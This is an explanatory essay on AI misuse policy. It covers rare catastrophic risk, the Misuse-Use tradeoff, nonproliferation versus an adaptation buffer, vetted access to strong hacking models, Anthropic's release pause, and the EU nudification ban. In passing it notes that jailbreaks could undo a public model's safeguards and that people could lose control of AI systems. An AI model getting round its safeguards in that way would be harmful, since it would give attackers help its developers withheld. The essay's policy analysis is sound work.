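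If the attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of n years without one is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for ten years and 37% for a hundred, so there may be no data on it for a century. If a company drops a safeguard and the risk triples to 3% a year, there is still a 74% chance that the next ten years pass without an attack, and the company might conclude that it never needed the safeguard. Even 30 years without an attack would be statistically compatible with a yearly risk of almost 10%. By then people would also be using very different models, so the record would be a poor guide to the current danger.

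If an attack did happen, better safeguards afterwards would not bring back the people it killed.

Developers therefore need other evidence. They can pay experts to attack their safeguards, measure how much a model helps novices with dangerous tasks, and investigate users they stopped early. These are surrogate measures, like blood sugar in the ACCORD trial. That trial could follow patients to see whether lowering their blood sugar improved their health, but nobody can check these measures against outcomes in the same way, which is a reason to leave a large margin for error.

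### The tradeoff between misuse and use

A larger margin usually means blocking more honest requests. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They suggest estimating it by multiplying two numbers:

Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

One formula for judging a restriction multiplies two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of that harm the restriction prevents divided by the share of that benefit it removes. The product is the harm prevented for each unit of benefit lost, so a restriction does more good than damage if the product is above 1.

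Suppose a model provides 1,000,000 units of benefit and causes 100,000 units of harm, for a Value Ratio of 0.1. A filter that prevents 80% of the harm and loses 2% of the benefit has a Targetedness Ratio of 40. The product of the two ratios is 4, because the filter prevents 80,000 units of harm and loses 20,000 units of benefit. A cruder filter might prevent 26% of the harm and lose 9% of the benefit. Its product is about 0.3, so people would be better off without it. These percentages come from OpenAI's detector of AI-written text, which caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Anderljung and Hazell doubted that it was accurate enough to use against phishing.

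The formula works best for common misuse, where someone can count the harm. For a rare attack, its result depends mostly on a guess about the attack's probability. If the yearly chance in the earlier example could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the expected harm could range from 1,000 to 100,000 units, so the same restriction could look wasteful or essential depending on the guess.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act later, by limiting the harm or punishing the offender, because by then it is clearer what the person was doing. But they think restricting what AI can do, or who can use it, is warranted when later measures are too weak, the possible harm is large, and misuse can be restricted without losing much legitimate use.

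Their example of toxic chemicals meets these conditions fairly well. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery program that normally avoided toxic molecules and set it to search for them instead. In a few hours on an old laptop, it listed more than 40,000, including some it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Drug companies need such programs but seldom need the most toxic results, so a developer could block those and approve exceptions for researchers working on antidotes.

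However, the researchers had built the program from public data and software, so other people could do the same. An attacker with a list of molecules would also still have to make the chemical and spread it. Anderljung and Hazell think controls on those steps, such as making chemical suppliers screen their orders, probably matter more than controls on the AI.

### Using the adaptation buffer

Some people want to keep dangerous AI abilities away from the public indefinitely, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, have proposed a nonproliferation policy. Under it, governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard the parameters of dangerous models, and technical safeguards would stop the models from helping attackers.

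In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner accepts much of the reasoning behind this. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, that society cannot reliably stop them, and that one success could be enough. But she thinks lasting nonproliferation would fail and would also threaten people's freedom.

Toner's argument depends on the difference between the most advanced models and a fixed level of ability. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so only a few organisations can build them, and a government can keep track of those few. But the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly, as AISI has also observed. She notes that a task that needs one of the world's best computing clusters can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. A terrorist needs only a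 fixed ability, such as being able to make a known virus.

She imagines what would have happened if bombs had needed less and less uranium each year. Inspectors could have started by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have had to watch anyone with a large piece of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI controls would likewise have to become more intrusive each year while working less well.

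Toner would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time before an ability spreads, which AISI also describes. During it, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can help power companies improve their security, put the best models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She supports limited delays in releasing models because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting defenders start sooner. In 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens.

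### Resilience and extraordinary powers

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also argue for building defences, but they are more worried about what governments might do in the meantime. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers can surprise even its developers and that this justifies extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

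Kapoor and Narayanan call a government action more extraordinary the more it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers. They don't rule out such actions, but they want stronger justification for each of these features.

Their main evidence comes from computer security. For years, defenders and attackers have both been able to download tools that find software flaws far faster than any person can. Governments did not ban the tools, and defenders gained a lot from them, partly because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The American government tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later abandoned most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

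These examples support using AI for defence, but they are weaker evidence about biological weapons. A software company can patch millions of computers automatically, but no one can update human immune systems that way. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

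They also worry that restrictions will keep expanding. Controlling one company's release does little if people can download a similar model a few months later, so the government would also have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps research. Anyone who proposes extraordinary powers should therefore say in advance where those powers would end.

### When the buffer is too short

An adaptation buffer helps only if somebody can build the defence in time. If an ability spreads six months after it first appears and the defence takes two years to build, people are exposed for 18 months. At the earlier example's expected harm of 10,000 units a year, that comes to 15,000 units. If restrictions delay the spread by another year, the exposure falls to six months and the expected harm to 5,000 units. If nobody builds the defence, the extra year only delays the harm.

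Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have not invested enough in defence. They blame slow lawmaking and the difficulty of getting many agencies to work together, and they want governments to improve on both. But if hospitals and power companies will not be ready for years, Kapoor and Narayanan's opponents have a stronger case for delaying release now, even if better government would be the best solution in the long run.

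Toner concedes that her approach may not be enough. AI could advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Then there would be almost no buffer. She still prefers to build defences as fast as possible, because she does not believe lasting restrictions would hold.

The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) goes further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calling for a pause in AI research and development and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He also thinks governments should be able to block releases, despite the risk of bad decisions, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. But he mainly worries that people will lose control of AI systems, a danger Toner sets aside in her argument because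 society has much less experience with it. She suspects that some supporters of nonproliferation talk about terrorists because worries about AI takeover sound less respectable. The risk of losing control might justify a pause even if her argument about misuse is right, but supporters of a pause should then defend it on those grounds.

### Models for vetted defenders

In 2026 developers applied something like Toner's approach to hacking. They gave their strongest models to chosen defenders first and a more restricted version to the public.

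Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April. About 50 organisations used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). In June the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. Anthropic considered Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, too dangerous to release to the public.

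This arrangement depends on the safeguards holding. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that if people can easily jailbreak Fable, releasing it creates some of the danger that Anthropic avoided by withholding Mythos. The US government restricted Fable soon after its release. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, which would give officials their own short buffer.

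Anthropic has since given more defenders access. In August it added Mythos 5 to its security product and announced a $35 million fund to secure open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the level that suits their work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's public models block most cyber work and that the company is still trying to reduce mistaken blocks on secure coding.

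OpenAI and Google have similar schemes. In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber for a small group of approved customers. Researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). They also built working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with an earlier model. Google gives vetted defenders a version of Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber safeguards.

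Those results show why a company might not want everyone to have such a model, and why defenders need it. Vetting improves the Targetedness Ratio because the company can consider who is asking, so it can give an approved engineer help that it would refuse a stranger.

Vetting also leaves people out. A large software company can easily prove that it has a security team, but a small hospital may not have one, and Kapoor and Narayanan list hospitals, schools and small government agencies among the worst-defended organisations. They call Glasswing important but insufficient. Finding 588 new flaws protects nobody until programmers fix them and users install the fixes. Both must happen before attackers get a comparable model, and open-weight models have recently been only months behind in hacking ability.

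### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones. The pause will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models needed.

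Anthropic compared its filters with a standard, found them inadequate and held back its products, without citing an attack or a rise in banned accounts. A company has to act this way if it cannot wait for feedback. But outsiders cannot properly judge the decision without knowing the standard and how far the filters fell short of it.

In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

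That competition makes it hard to rely on voluntary pauses. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if a model's abilities reached a certain threshold and the company could not be certain of its safety. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The company could end its current pause for the same reason. Amodei now proposes a law that would let the government block dangerous releases by any company, which would reduce the pressure from domestic competitors but not from foreign ones.

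Even so, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, but he does not promise zero risk. Since nobody can guarantee that a kind of misuse will never happen, refusing to tolerate it means continuing to fund more prevention even when nothing has gone wrong.

### A ban with little to lose

A ban does much less harm when the product has almost no legitimate use. The European Union's ban on nudification apps, which are made to produce fake nudes, applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

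The AI Act bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. The ban, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), applies to both selling and using such a system. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An adult performer can still consent to having an AI system alter her images.

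Many image generators have legitimate uses but can also make fake nudes. The law does not ban these generators outright. Their providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as ways to detect abuse, before they can sell them in the EU (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Those safeguards will wrongly block some honest users. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a filter that blocks the swimming term "breast stroke".

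Unlike rare catastrophes, fake nudes are common and victims can report them, so regulators will get feedback. The argument for a ban is that each image can do lasting harm to the person in it, while society loses almost nothing if an app made for this purpose disappears. Anderljung and Hazell noted in 2023 that a restriction that destroys all the value of a product like DeepNude, an early app of this kind, is a good thing.

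Regulators still have to enforce a ban against the companies that offer the apps. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU one day after the ban took effect. One day is too early to judge the law, but regulators will have to keep looking for these sites and their replacements. A government that bans an activity may still need to enforce the ban repeatedly, as police do against booters.

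### A test for sorting misuse

These cases suggest four questions to ask before deciding whether to manage a kind of misuse or try to prevent every case.

| | How bad is the worst case? | Can anyone undo it? | How soon does feedback arrive? | What would strict limits cost honest users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Many people lose their savings | Banks can return money, but distress may last | Days to many months | A great deal, because scams use ordinary language |
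| Sexual deepfakes | Lasting harm to each person pictured | Rarely, because copies survive | Often days, if the victim finds out | Almost nothing for nudification apps, more for general image tools |
| Cyberattacks | From an interrupted game to a failed power grid | Usually for data with good backups, never for deaths | Minutes for a crash, months for hidden spying | A great deal, because defenders use the same methods |
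| Biological weapons | An epidemic that kills very large numbers of people | No | Possibly none before the first attack | Little for most people, more for some scientists |

If a single case of misuse could be catastrophic and irreversible, developers should restrict the help their models give before anyone has caused harm. They can refuse almost everyone if few honest users need that help, or vet users if many do. If the worst case is less severe, developers should first consider how much restrictions would burden honest users. A ban makes sense when it would barely affect them, and managing the misuse makes more sense when strict limits would burden them heavily. In either case, developers should be more cautious when feedback is slow, because mistakes will go unnoticed for longer.

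Claims that a misuse is too severe to tolerate need evidence, because people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology. To justify a restriction, a developer should have to show that its model gives attackers help they could not easily get elsewhere, and it should review the restriction once that help is widely available. This would partly meet Kapoor and Narayanan's demand that people who want restrictions explain where they would stop.

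Most fraud should be managed over the long term. A developer could prevent more of it by refusing to translate messages about money, but millions of honest people would lose a useful service. Fraud is also common enough that investigators get enough cases to learn from.

Governments can ban apps made to produce sexual deepfakes. General image tools can also make them, so providers still need safeguards to reduce misuse, and platforms still need to remove the images that get through.

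The same skills can interrupt a video game or shut down a hospital, so cyberattacks don't fit into one category. Developers can manage minor attacks with warnings, bans and takedowns. For models that can find and exploit hundreds of unknown flaws, limiting access to vetted users is a reasonable compromise while defenders fix them. Developers should loosen that restriction as open-weight models gain the same ability, because by then it would mostly keep help from honest people.

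The case for restriction is strongest for biological weapons. Few people need detailed help with the most dangerous pathogens, and developers can vet the scientists who do. Developers of open-weight models have to decide what to restrict before release. Governments should also make DNA suppliers screen their orders, because an attacker who gets instructions from a downloaded model may still need to buy the materials.
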